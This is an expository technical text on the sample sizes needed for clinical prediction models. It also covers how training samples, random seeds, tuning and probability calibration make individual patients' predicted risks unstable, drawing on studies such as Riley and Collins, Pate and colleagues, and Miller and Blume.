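| Patients (deaths) | Model | Predictors | Events per parameter | Average MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 (2,851) | Logistic regression | 7 | 407 | 0.0027 |
| 752 (53) | Logistic regression with lasso | 7 | 7.5 | 0.019 |
| 752 (53) | Logistic regression with lasso | 7, plus 20 random numbers | 2 | 0.029 |
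| 752 (53) | Logistic regression | 7, plus 20 random numbers | 2 | 0.038 |
| 500 (35) | Logistic regression with lasso | 8 | 4 | 0.023 |
| 300 (21) | Logistic regression | 7 | 3 | 0.03 |

The average error of 0.03 was large relative to the average risk of death, which was only 0.07. Some patients had much larger errors, up to 0.17 with 300 training patients, compared with a maximum of 0.02 with the full dataset. With 300 training patients, the bootstrap models gave estimates from 0.1 to 0.8 for someone whose original estimate was 0.5. A doctor could reasonably treat 0.1 as low risk and 0.8 as high risk.

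The model trained on 500 patients had an AUC of 0.82, slightly above the 0.80 of the model trained on everyone, and 95% of the bootstrap models had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.82. These results would have looked good in a publication, but a patient with an estimate of 0.2 got estimates from about 0 to 0.8 from the bootstrap models, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the full data. Riley and colleagues also calculated how often a refitted model would put a patient on the other side of a treatment threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, some patients with an estimate of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance of getting a new estimate below it.

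The lasso penalty helped only partly when there were many irrelevant predictors. It keeps some predictors and drops the rest, and in small samples it kept different ones each time, including some of the random numbers.

Riley and Collins also trained random forests on the 752 patients with seven predictors. With the software's default settings, which let each tree grow without limit, the average error was 0.047, more than twice that of lasso regression on the same patients. Limiting the trees to a depth of three reduced the error to 0.019, the same as the regression. A tree without a depth limit can keep splitting until its groups contain only a few patients, while a tree of depth three has at most eight groups, so each estimate is based on more patients. Letting the program choose the settings from the data made the forest less stable than either version. Holding back 300 patients to recalibrate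 the depth-three forest raised its error to 0.045.

Neither paper refitted neural networks or support vector machines, but the results suggest that a flexible method's settings can matter as much as a large change in the number of patients.

### Drawing new samples from two million people

Bootstrap samples all come from the same few hundred patients, so they only approximate new samples. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, drew real new samples from British primary-care records for about 1.87 million women and 1.79 million men, treating each group as a whole population. They took 1,000 samples of a given size from each population and fitted a Cox model, a regression for the time until an event, to each sample. The models predicted the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease from nine variables. They then used the 1,000 models to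 predict risks for the same separate group of people.

The table covers women whose risk was 9–10% according to a model trained on the whole population. The middle column gives the median, across these women, of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a woman's 1,000 predicted risks. The C-statistic extends the AUC to outcomes that happen over time.

| Training patients | Range of one woman's risk, in percentage points | C-statistic, middle 95% of models |
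|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 14.4 | 0.802–0.864 |
| 2,954 | 9.6 | 0.856–0.867 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.865–0.868 |
| 50,000 | 2.3 | 0.867–0.868 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 0.868 |

At 1,434 patients, the minimum size according to a published formula for regression models, the range was wider than the risk itself. The sample size in the second row meets the older rule of ten events per predictor. Doctors in Britain at the time used a 10% threshold for offering statins, so the choice of training sample could easily have determined the recommendation for these women.

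The ranges shrink roughly with the square root of the number of patients. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 patients divided the range by 3.3, close to the square root of ten (3.2). Halving the range for an individual therefore takes about four times as many patients. The C-statistic levels off much sooner. At 10,000 patients it was within 0.003 of its final value, but a woman's predicted risk could still vary by five points. Keeping just the third of models with the best C-statistics narrowed the range at 10,000 patients only slightly, from 5.2 points to 4.3.

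A model this unstable can still be useful for some purposes. Pate and colleagues also measured net benefit, which counts the people correctly flagged for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those flagged unnecessarily. For women, it was 0.017 to 0.021 for models trained on 1,434 patients and 0.022 for the model trained on the whole population. A statin programme could reduce heart attacks using an unstable model, although who received the tablets would depend on which model was used. Riley and colleagues accept this, but point out that most consultations are about one patient.

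### How many similar patients stand behind one prediction?

Another way to express instability is the effective sample size, the number of similar patients on which one individual's prediction in effect rests. Suppose a doctor could observe $N^*$ patients identical to the one in the room, each with a risk $p$, and used the share who died as the prediction. The variance of that share would be $p(1-p)/N^*$. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's prediction across training samples gives

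$$N^* = \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{Var}(\hat p)}$$

A prediction that varies a lot is no more precise than one based on a few patients. In Riley and Collins's simulation with 100 training patients, the estimates for a person with a true risk of 0.5 ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. If these estimates roughly followed a bell curve, a range that wide among 1,000 of them implies a standard deviation of about 0.11. The effective sample size is then 0.25 divided by 0.11², or about 20 of the 100 patients.

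Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, calculated effective sample sizes for five kinds of model trained on the 23,034 American patients in the GUSTO data, with the same 15 candidate predictors. XGBoost, one of the five, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The last two columns show what each median would imply for a patient with a risk of 0.3. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / N^*}$, where $N^*$ is the median effective sample size, and the range extends about two standard deviations either side of 0.3.

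| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest and highest | Standard deviation at a risk of 0.3 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 and 63,125 | 0.009 | 0.28–0.32 |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59 and 6,299 | 0.010 | 0.28–0.32 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 and 2,595 | 0.024 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 and 942 | 0.033 | 0.24–0.36 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 and 1,643 | 0.23 | 0–0.75 |

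On patients from other countries, all five models had an AUC of 0.82 or 0.83, so the AUCs alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer one model over another. The neural network's median prediction was as uncertain as an average over 193 patients, although the network was trained on more than 23,000. The random forest used default settings, and limiting its tree depth would probably have raised the equivalent number of patients for its predictions.

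The ranges in the table are only illustrations. The medians cover all patients, most of whom had a low risk of death, and a patient with a risk of 0.3 may have a higher or lower effective sample size than the median. A regression can also produce effective sample sizes larger than the dataset, such as the 63,125, which happened for patients with extremely low predicted risks.

For a regression with fixed predictors, the effective sample size grows in proportion to the training set. With 250 training patients, logistic regression would have a median effective sample size of about 27, and a risk of 0.3 would then have a range of about 0.13 to 0.47. The same scaling would give the neural network an effective sample size of two, but that figure is much rougher because tuning on 250 patients would normally lead to a simpler network.

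Thomassen and colleagues also tested the bootstrap on simulated data for which they could approximate the right answer. Resampling patients, as Riley and Collins do, gave accurate results for the two regressions, but it made neural networks look less stable than they were and random forests look much more stable than they were. Another version did better for all five models. It keeps the patients' features, draws new outcomes at random from the fitted model's predicted risks, and retrains on those. Thomassen and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed to save computing time, so their tests leave out the instability that comes from tuning.

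### How many patients do flexible methods need?

van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, made an early attempt to answer this for medical data. They started from three groups of patients: 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. They copied each group between six and 20 times to make large artificial populations. Then they fitted five methods to each population and used each fitted model in turn to generate new outcomes, so that every method had a chance to compete on data that suited it. Finally, they trained every method on larger and larger samples, 100 times per size, and measured the AUC on the other half of the population.

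The paper's main measure was optimism, the AUC on the training patients minus the AUC on the validation patients. It counted a method as having enough data when its optimism fell below 0.01. Logistic regression generally reached that level with 20 to 50 events per variable, although on the head and neck data it usually needed 55 to 127. Support vector machines, neural networks and random forests often still had optimism above 0.01 with more than 200 events per variable. The paper concluded that such methods may need more than ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression, and that researchers should use them only with very large datasets.

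That conclusion is 12 years old and has some weaknesses. The methods mostly used default settings, and tuning might have reduced the overfitting. Copies of the same patient could also appear in both the training and validation halves, which helps methods that memorise patients.

Later work supports the direction of the result for neural networks. Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, used 16 public datasets with 70,000 to a million patients each. They drew samples of increasing size, measured the AUC by cross-validation and fitted a learning curve, which describes how performance changes with the number of patients $n$. Their usual formula was

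$$\text{AUC}(n) = a\,n^{b} + c$$

where $c$ is the AUC with unlimited data and $b$ is negative. If $a = -1$, $b = -0.5$ and $c = 0.85$, for example, the AUC is 0.80 with 400 patients and 0.83 with 2,500, and reaching 0.84 takes 10,000.

Silvey and Liu looked for the size at which each method came within 0.02 of its own AUC on the full dataset.

| Method | Median patients needed | Range over 16 datasets |
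|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 204–6,798 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 250–140,499 |
| XGBoost | 9,960 | 960–65,556 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 1,824–180,835 |

The small neural network, which had one hidden layer of 20 units, needed 1,824 patients even on the easiest dataset. It needed more on datasets where the condition was rarer.

Silvey and Liu compared each method with its own best result, which was often higher for the flexible methods, so a neural network trained on fewer than 12,298 patients is not necessarily worse than regression. On one dataset about cholesterol, the full-data AUC was 0.714 for the neural network and 0.669 for logistic regression, so part of the extra data went toward a better model. The datasets also varied in quality, as half of them were artificial expansions of smaller real ones. Pate and colleagues found that a stable AUC is a poor guide to individual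 risks.

Silvey and Liu did not test support vector machines, so the 2014 simulation gives more direct evidence about those models. For tree methods, the trauma study *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* found an even larger gap in one of its two patient registries, where logistic regression gave stable results from 25 events per parameter and XGBoost only at 1,000, the largest size tested. In the other registry, which was Swedish, the two methods performed almost the same at every size.

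### What researchers use in practice

In published studies, the types of model that need the most data per predictor often have the least. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022) reviewed 62 cancer papers from 2019 in *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*. The median number of events per predictor was 8 for regression models, 3.4 for other single methods such as neural networks and support vector machines, and 1.7 for combinations of models such as random forests.

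A newer review, *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025), found little improvement. It examined 36 cancer studies published in December 2022, 20 of which built support vector machines. The median training set had 310 patients. Only one study justified its sample size, using a learning curve that its researchers judged steady beyond 200 patients.

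Tsegaye and colleagues could calculate the minimum sample size for a regression model in 17 of the studies. Five met it, and the median shortfall was 302 patients with the outcome. The true shortfall is probably larger, since the studies used more flexible methods than regression. Seventeen studies also excluded patients with missing values, and in the six that gave numbers, this removed 69% of all patients.

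The Sahara study by Alzaharani and Hannan had 250 training patients for 160 inputs, which falls well short by the same measure. For a yes-or-no answer, the number of events is the size of the smaller group, so it can't exceed 125. Even a medicine that half the patients took would give fewer than one event per input, and one that five patients took would give 0.03.

### Setting the sample size in advance

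The old rule of ten events per predictor doesn't account for how well the predictors work or how common the outcome is. For regression, researchers now often use formulas that Riley and others published in 2019, available in a program called pmsampsize. From the expected share of patients with the outcome, the expected AUC and the number of parameters, the program calculates the smallest sample that meets three conditions: overfitting should exaggerate the predictors' effects by no more than 10%, a measure of overall fit should be overstated by no more than 0.05, and the average risk should be accurate to within 0.05.

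The overfitting condition usually requires the most patients. Its formula is

$$n = \frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln\left(1 - R^2/S\right)}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is 0.9 for a 10% limit, and $R^2$ (the Cox–Snell version) measures how much of the variation in the outcome the predictors explain. For seven predictors and an $R^2$ of 0.08, this gives the 752 patients that Riley and Collins used.

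Tsegaye and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer in healthy people, 5% of whom will develop it. The model has 37 predictors but 49 parameters, because predictors with three categories or a curved effect need two parameters each. With an expected AUC of 0.68, it needs training data from at least 21,586 people, including 1,080 who develop lung cancer. The old rule of 10 cancers per parameter would have required 490.

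The formulas have limits even for regression. In *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) point out that the formulas target average performance over many possible samples, while a hospital has only one. Their measure of performance is the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out by the right amount and below 1 when they are too extreme. A sample size that gives an average slope of 0.9 may still produce many models with much lower slopes. Pavlou and colleagues propose choosing a size at which, for example, 80% of models would have a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. They also report that the overfitting formula gives sizes that are much too small when the AUC is 0.8 or higher, a level reported for many published models.

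Simulation avoids some of these problems and can handle methods other than regression. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, describe a program called pmsims that works in four steps:

1. The developer chooses a way to generate artificial patients, a type of model, a measure of performance and the largest acceptable loss compared with unlimited data.
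2. The program adjusts the artificial patients until a model trained on a very large number of them performs as expected.
3. It trains models on samples of many sizes, tests them on new artificial patients and estimates a learning curve, concentrating on sizes near the likely answer.
4. It reports the smallest size at which at least 80% of the models perform acceptably.

The number of patients needed depends heavily on the choices in the first step. Shamsutdinova and colleagues compared several methods for estimating this number under three sets of assumptions about patients. The first set had 10 predictors and an outcome in 6.3% of patients, and the estimates for logistic regression ran from 200 to 6,000 patients. Two simulation programs with the same target gave 3,510 and 940. Machine learning methods, which in their study included support vector machines and neural networks, needed about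 five to ten times as many patients as regression, with estimates from 2,000 to tens of thousands.

The standard version of pmsims covers only regression models, so a developer planning a neural network must supply the code for it. The standard version also doesn't account for missing data. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* applies full simulation to random forests, boosted trees and several penalised regressions.

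A hospital that is still collecting patients can use the data it has so far to decide when to stop. Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development*, simulated this by putting the records of 20,413 intensive care patients in Boston in random order. The task was to predict sudden kidney injury from six measurements. Based on an earlier study, they expected an AUC of 0.78, for which the formulas gave a sample size of 342 patients. They then added patients 100 at a time, refitting the model and running 200 bootstrap samples at each step, until the model met a stopping rule at two sample sizes in a row.

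| Stopping rule for a plain logistic regression | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Planned in advance with the formulas | 342 |
| No more than a 10% average chance of a patient landing on the wrong side of a 10% risk threshold | 800 |
| Calibration slope of at least 0.9 after correction for overfitting | 1,100 |
| Average 95% range of a patient's risk no wider than 0.1 | 1,500 |
| Average greatest distance from a patient's estimate to either end of that range no more than 0.05 | 1,800 |

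The planned sample size was too small mainly because the AUC turned out to be 0.67. With that AUC, the formulas would have given 994 patients, close to the 1,100 required by the calibration rule. Getting stable risk estimates for individual patients took even more. With 100 training patients, the range of a patient's estimated risk was 0.36 wide on average. Adding a curved effect for one predictor raised the calibration requirement from 1,100 to 1,700.

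Collecting data this way can also reduce the number of patients needed. If Legha and colleagues had expected an AUC of 0.6, the formulas would have given a sample size of 2,931 patients, but they could have stopped at 1,100 under the calibration rule. However, they tested only logistic regression, and they recommend choosing the rules' cut-offs with patients and clinicians.

Most hospital models use records that already exist, so nobody can recruit more patients. The developer can then solve the overfitting formula for the number of parameters the data can support. With 300 patients and predictors as informative as those in the heart attack data, a logistic regression can have two parameters. If the predictors were much stronger, with an $R^2$ of 0.3, it could have 12. A regression with the Sahara study's 160 inputs and the same $R^2$ would need about 3,950 patients to predict a single medicine.

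## Why retraining or retuning changes the result on the same patients

A hospital can train on the same patients, features and labels and still get a different model each time. With a neural network, the cause is mostly the random seed. A support vector machine with fixed settings doesn't start from random values, but developers usually choose its settings using a random split of the patients, and its probabilities come from a second model fitted to its scores.

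### What the seed controls in a neural network

In scikit-learn's *MLPClassifier*, one seed fixes the starting weights and the order in which the program processes the patients' records. If the developer turns on early stopping, the seed also fixes which patients the program sets aside to decide when to stop training.

The order of the patients matters because the program corrects the weights after each batch, and a default batch has at most 200 patients. The program reshuffles the patients before each round and, with 250 training patients, splits them into batches of 200 and 50. It averages the corrections within a batch, so each patient in the small batch has about four times as much influence on their batch's correction as each patient in the large batch. With 200 patients or fewer, there is only one batch, and the order makes no difference apart from rounding.

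By default, training ends when the loss has not improved noticeably for ten rounds in a row, or after 200 rounds. With early stopping, the program instead sets aside a tenth of the training patients and uses its accuracy on them to decide when to stop. With 250 training patients, that is 25 people, so a single prediction changing from right to wrong lowers the accuracy by four percentage points. Runs with different random seeds set aside different patients and can end after quite different numbers of rounds.

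According to the documentation, the default training method, Adam, works well with thousands of patients. For small datasets, the documentation suggests L-BFGS, which uses every patient at every step. This removes the effect of batch order, but the network still starts from random weights.

### How a random start survives training

Training removes the effect of the random starting weights only where the data determine the final weights. Suppose every training patient has either both of two ECG findings or neither. The two inputs are then identical, and backpropagation gives their weights the same correction at every step, so any initial difference between those weights remains after training.

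Suppose a network with no hidden layer has one weight for each of two findings, and every training patient has both findings or neither. Training raises both weights by 1. If they start at 0.2 and −0.2, they end at 1.2 and 0.8. With another seed, they might start at −0.2 and 0.2 and end at 0.8 and 1.2. Both networks add 2 to the log-odds of a patient with both findings, so they fit the training patients equally well. A new patient has only the first finding, and the rest of the record puts the log-odds at −1. The first network gives a log-odds of 0.2, a risk of 0.55, and the second gives −0.2, a risk of 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, only the first network predicts that the patient has the disease.

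Small datasets with many yes/no inputs contain many pairs of inputs that are identical across the training patients. Any two findings that occur only in the same single patient form such a pair. The data determine only the sum of the pair's two weights. A penalty on large weights would slowly pull the two weights together, but scikit-learn's default penalty is usually too weak to do so before training ends. A hidden layer adds more weights that the data do not determine.

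Developers have long known about this. Meyer, Balemi and Wearing (2000), in *Neural Nets*, advised training from several sets of starting weights and comparing the final models. They used market research data, and one of their networks had 53 weights for 61 weeks of drink sales. Their advice helps a developer avoid a run that ended in a poor local minimum of the loss, but it doesn't help in choosing between the two networks in the example, which have the same training loss.

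### One hundred retrainings of each model

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured the effects of the seed and the training sample separately. They simulated patients with five predictors, three of which affected the outcome, and about half the patients had the outcome. They trained each type of model 100 times on 500 patients and 100 times on 5,000, and used every model to predict the risks of the same 10,000 other people. In one version, each run used a new random sample of patients, and in the other, all 100 runs used the same patients and only the seed changed.

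They used two measures. The prediction interval width is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of one patient's predicted risks:

$$\text{width}_i = Q_{0.975}(\hat p_i) - Q_{0.025}(\hat p_i)$$

Here $\hat p_i$ stands for the 100 risks that the models give patient $i$. The decision flip rate is the share of pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of a threshold $\tau$:

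$$\text{flip rate}_i = \frac{2}{B(B-1)}\sum_{b<b'} \mathbb{1}\left[d_i^{(b)} \ne d_i^{(b')}\right]$$

$B$ is the number of models, and $d_i^{(b)}$ is 1 if model $b$ gives patient $i$ a risk of at least $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80 of 100 models put a patient at or above the threshold and 20 below it. Then 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs of models disagree, so the flip rate is about 0.32. The flip rate is highest, at just over one half, when the models split evenly.

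The table gives the average width for people whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5.

| Model | Weights | 500 patients, new samples | 500 patients, new seeds | 5,000 patients, new samples | 5,000 patients, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (L-BFGS) | 6 | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic regression trained in random batches | 6 | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression with squares and products | 21 | 0.407 | 0 | 0.130 | 0 |
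| Network with one hidden layer | 281 | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 33,841 | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

These differences barely showed up in the models' accuracy. With new samples of 500 patients, the five models averaged between 72.4% and 73.8% accuracy, and with 5,000 they all scored about 74%. At 500 patients, the two-layer network was only 0.4 percentage points less accurate than plain logistic regression, although its predictions for these people varied nearly twice as much.

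A model's number of weights does not reliably predict how unstable it is. The regression with 21 weights varied slightly more between samples of 500 than the network with 281. The regression did not vary with the seed, because its training method makes no random choices.

The loss of a logistic regression has a single minimum, so separate minima can't explain why the predictions of one trained in random batches still varied by 0.083 from seed to seed. The batch order and the point at which training stopped, perhaps with some remnant of the starting weights, must have caused this variation. They probably also cause part of the networks' variation. With 5,000 patients, this regression varied more from seed to seed than either network did, contrary to Miller and Blume's description of networks as consistently more variable than logistic regression.

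### Is the seed as important as the sample?

Miller and Blume conclude that changing the seed can cause variation "comparable" to drawing a new training set. Their appendix supports this with 5,000 patients but not with 500. With 5,000 patients, the widths from changing only the seed are 54% and 60% of the widths from new samples for the two networks. With 500 patients, both are about 28%. In the other risk groups, the figures are 54–65% with 5,000 patients and 10–28% with 500.

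The seed's share of the variation grows with the number of patients because variation between seeds shrinks more slowly than variation between samples. With ten times as many patients, the two-layer network's variation between samples narrowed by a factor of 3.2, close to the square root of ten, as in the British primary-care data, but its variation between seeds narrowed by a factor of only 1.5.

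A hospital would gain even less than 28% by removing the seed's effect, because independent sources of variation add as squares. If the runs on new samples also had new seeds, and the predictions roughly followed a bell curve, the seed accounts for about 8% of the variance at 500 patients and 36% at 5,000. Removing all seed variation at 500 patients would narrow the two-layer network's width only from 0.49 to about 0.47. These shares are rough, partly because the seed-only runs all used one training set, and another 500 patients could have given a larger or smaller figure.

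For a few hundred records, the sample matters much more than the seed. But changing only the seed still gives a width of 0.14, which is large for a choice that has no medical meaning.

Most decisions were steadier than the risks. The decision threshold in the simulation was about 0.53, and for people with true risks below 0.2 or above 0.8, every model's average flip rate was at most 0.01, even with new samples of 500. Among people with true risks between 0.5 and 0.6, the two-layer network's flip rate was 0.40 with new samples and 0.08 with new seeds, so retraining it once from a new seed would change the decision for about one in 12 of them. At 5,000 patients, the flip rate with new seeds was 0.11 for this group, so more data did not reliably reduce it.

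Miller and Blume also ran the comparison on the GUSTO-I heart attack data, with a threshold of 0.07. The network's predictions again varied more than the regression's, mostly among patients with high predicted risks. Those risks were so far above the threshold that much of the variation did not affect the decision. It would still matter to a doctor telling a patient whether the risk of dying was 20% or 40%.

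### Fifty networks for the same images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, ran a similar experiment on medical images. They took networks already trained on ordinary photographs, gave each a new last layer with random weights, and trained the whole network on one of five medical datasets. They trained 50 copies for each dataset and network design, differing only in the starting weights of the last layer.

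The share of test images on which the 50 copies did not all give the same answer ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. These figures include images where only one copy gave a different answer from the other 49, in which case two copies picked at random would disagree only 4% of the time. The percentages also don't carry over to patient records, because image networks are far larger than anything a hospital would train on a table of symptoms.

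The difficulty of picking the best seed probably does carry over. Among the 50 copies of one design on breast ultrasound, accuracy varied by up to 16%. Yet only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment were statistically distinguishable from the best of their group. The networks that scored highest on the validation images, which developers use to choose between models, often did worse on the test images, and vice versa. The copy that the researchers had used to tune the hyperparameters did not stand out either. A developer who trains 50 networks and keeps the best scorer is therefore choosing largely by luck.

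Switching to a larger network can also change which patients get unstable results. On chest X-rays, a network with nearly four times as many weights was about as accurate as the smaller one, but about 5% of the images switched between unanimous and disputed predictions.

Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained networks should disagree about as often as each is wrong, if they are well calibrated as a group. Miller and Blume's simulation is a counterexample for small tables of patient data. Their networks were wrong about 26% of the time, but with 500 training patients, changing the random seed gave an average flip rate below 10% in every risk group. Much of the error came from chance in the outcomes, which no model could predict.

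### Choosing C and γ with a few hundred patients

scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* lists only one random step in its standard training program, a shuffle of the patients for the optional probability estimates. A separate program for straight boundaries does use random numbers during training and can give slightly different results on the same data, which a stricter stopping tolerance reduces.

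Most of the instability comes from the choice of $C$ and $\gamma$. Hsu and colleagues suggest a grid of 110 combinations. With five-fold cross-validation, the program trains 550 support vector machines and picks the combination that classifies the most held-out patients correctly.

With 250 patients, each correct prediction adds 0.4 percentage points to accuracy, so the leading combinations often differ by only one or two correct predictions. A new random split changes which 200 patients each machine learns from. This changes the predictions for some borderline patients, and a different combination can then score highest.

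A new sample of patients adds more noise. Suppose two combinations are equally good in the long run and disagree about 20 of the 250 patients. Each classifies 10 of those 20 correctly on average, but the difference between their numbers of correct classifications has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 patients. One combination will therefore often score about two percentage points higher by luck.

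Neighbouring values of $\gamma$ in the grid differ by a factor of four, so moving up one value raises every similarity to the fourth power. For the 67-year-old and the 37-year-old man in the Cleveland data, going from $\gamma = 1$ to $\gamma = 4$ lowers the similarity from 0.47 to 0.05. If the younger man is a support vector, his influence on the older man's predicted diagnosis falls from substantial to almost none. A change in $C$ can partly compensate, so two combinations of $C$ and $\gamma$ may draw similar boundaries where there are many patients. They are more likely to give different predictions for unusual patients, who have few others near them.

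A developer can avoid this by not tuning. The defaults in scikit-learn's *SVC* are $C = 1$ and

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\text{number of features} \times \text{variance of all values in the table}}$$

For 13 features converted to z-scores, the variance is 1 and $\gamma$ is always 1/13, or about 0.077. Without z-scores, both the variance and $\gamma$ depend on the sample. Fixed settings are steadier but can be less accurate, as in the example by Hsu and colleagues.

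Neural networks have the same problem, and their cross-validation scores also depend on the random seed. When developers tune the number of hidden units, the penalty and other settings, they may choose a value because its networks happened to get good starting weights.

### Turning a score into a probability

The usual way to turn a support vector machine's score into a probability is Platt scaling, which fits the curve

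$$P(\text{disease} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{A f(x) + B}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the score, positive on the "disease" side of the boundary, and $A$ (normally negative) and $B$ are two numbers estimated from the training patients. The standard program in scikit-learn does this in four steps:

1. It shuffles the training patients and divides them into five parts.
2. It trains a machine on four parts and scores the fifth, until every patient has a score from a machine that did not learn from that patient.
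3. It fits $A$ and $B$ to these scores and the patients' labels by logistic regression.
4. It trains a final machine on all the patients, as scikit-learn describes, and converts that machine's scores with the fitted curve.

The curve that converts a support vector machine's scores into risks has to be fitted to held-out scores. The machine separates its own training patients too well, so a curve fitted to their scores would give risks too close to 0 and 1. But the held-out scores come from five machines, each trained on 80% of the patients, while the hospital applies the curve to a sixth machine trained on all of them.

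The score and the probability can therefore lead to different classifications. Suppose $A = -1.5$ and $B = 0.3$. A patient with a score of 0.1 is on the "disease" side of the boundary, but the curve gives a probability of 0.46, which is "no disease" at a threshold of 0.5. With $B = 0.1$, the probability would be 0.51. The value of $B$ depends on the sample and, less strongly, on the shuffle. For a fairly accurate machine, its standard error is at least about 0.15 with 250 training patients and 0.4 with 40. An error of 0.4 moves a risk of 0.50 to 0.60, in addition to any error in the boundary.

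The *SVC* documentation calls the resulting probabilities "meaningless" on very small datasets, without saying how small. One likely reason is that healthy patients can get higher held-out scores than sick ones. Suppose there are five sick and five healthy patients, and the features have almost nothing to do with the disease. When the program holds out two sick patients, the machine trains on three sick and five healthy, so its boundary shifts towards calling people healthy and the two sick patients get low scores. When the program holds out two healthy patients, the boundary shifts the other way and those two get high scores. The regression may then fit a curve on which a higher score means a lower risk.

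In June 2026, scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) deprecated the built-in probability option, and the developers plan to remove it in version 1.11. They say the option isn't thread-safe, meaning it can go wrong when a program runs several tasks at once. Their recommended replacement also fits a curve by cross-validation and applies it to a machine trained on all the patients, so it doesn't solve the small-sample problem. If a hospital only needs to rank patients, the library's guide suggests using the scores directly.

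### Five methods for suspected blood clots

Yusufujiang and colleagues' comparison of methods shows how much these steps can matter even with plenty of patients. They used six predictors: age, sex, cancer, an earlier clot, a blood test called D-dimer, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely. The sample-size formula for logistic regression gave 266 patients as enough, and they had 6,087, of whom 1,146 had a deep vein thrombosis. They tuned the models by ten-fold cross-validation to maximise the AUC, then flagged everyone with a risk above 2%. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they come from rounded sensitivities and specificities.

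| Method | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Clots missed | Patients correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 20 | 1,500 |
| Ridge regression (with a penalty on large weights) | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 210 | 3,700 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 220 | 4,000 |

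The support vector machine flagged everyone because it estimated every patient's risk at 2% or higher. Its training doesn't penalise patients who are safely on the correct side of the margin, so their scores contain little information about whether the risk is 1% or 8%. Platt scaling can't recover a difference that is missing from the scores. For one patient, logistic regression estimated a risk of 1.1%, the network 1.2% and the support vector machine 10%.

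Ridge regression also flagged everyone, although it ranked patients as well as ordinary regression did. It gave the same patient a risk of 2.8%, just above the threshold. The penalty pulls all predicted risks towards the average, here 19%, without changing the ranking much. AUC depends only on the ranking, so choosing the penalty by AUC does almost nothing to check the size of the risks.

The network's result is harder to explain because Yusufujiang and colleagues describe the network as well calibrated, but about 5% of the patients it cleared had a clot. If their predicted risks of below 2% were accurate, fewer than 2% should have had one. An error of this size near zero is easy to miss on a calibration plot that covers all risks from 0 to 1. Using the network instead of logistic regression would have spared about 2,200 more people without a clot from further tests, but it would also have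 missed about 190 more clots.

Large differences in estimated risk did not always move a patient across the 2% threshold. Another patient's estimates from the five methods ranged from 3% with the random forest to 37% with the neural network.

The researchers scored the models on the same patients used to fit them. This probably inflates the measured performance of the flexible methods more than that of the regressions, and a test on new patients might change the table. Reusing the patients does not account for the disagreements between methods about individual patients. Yusufujiang and colleagues also cite an earlier study of cardiovascular disease in which a neural network gave risks of 2.4% to 7.2% to people whose risk was about 10% on an established score.

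### More than 59,000 models for the same 100 patients

A developer makes many choices besides the method. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) estimated the combined effect of such choices for women with a possibly malignant ovarian tumour. They started from a logistic regression with six predictors, then varied how they fitted the model in 33 ways, including different penalties, curves and tree-based methods. They also used six ways of measuring the tumour or filling in missing values, and patients from three hospitals.

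This gave 594 versions. They trained each one on 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models, and used every model to predict the risks of the same 100 women. They repeated this at three sample sizes, using artificial patients generated from the real ones to get large enough samples. The table gives the average range that contained the middle 95% of a woman's predicted risks. It also gives the average share of models whose predictions differed from the majority's on whether her risk was above 10%, the level for recommending surgery.

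| Training patients | Range, one version | Range, all versions | Models in the minority, one version | Models in the minority, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

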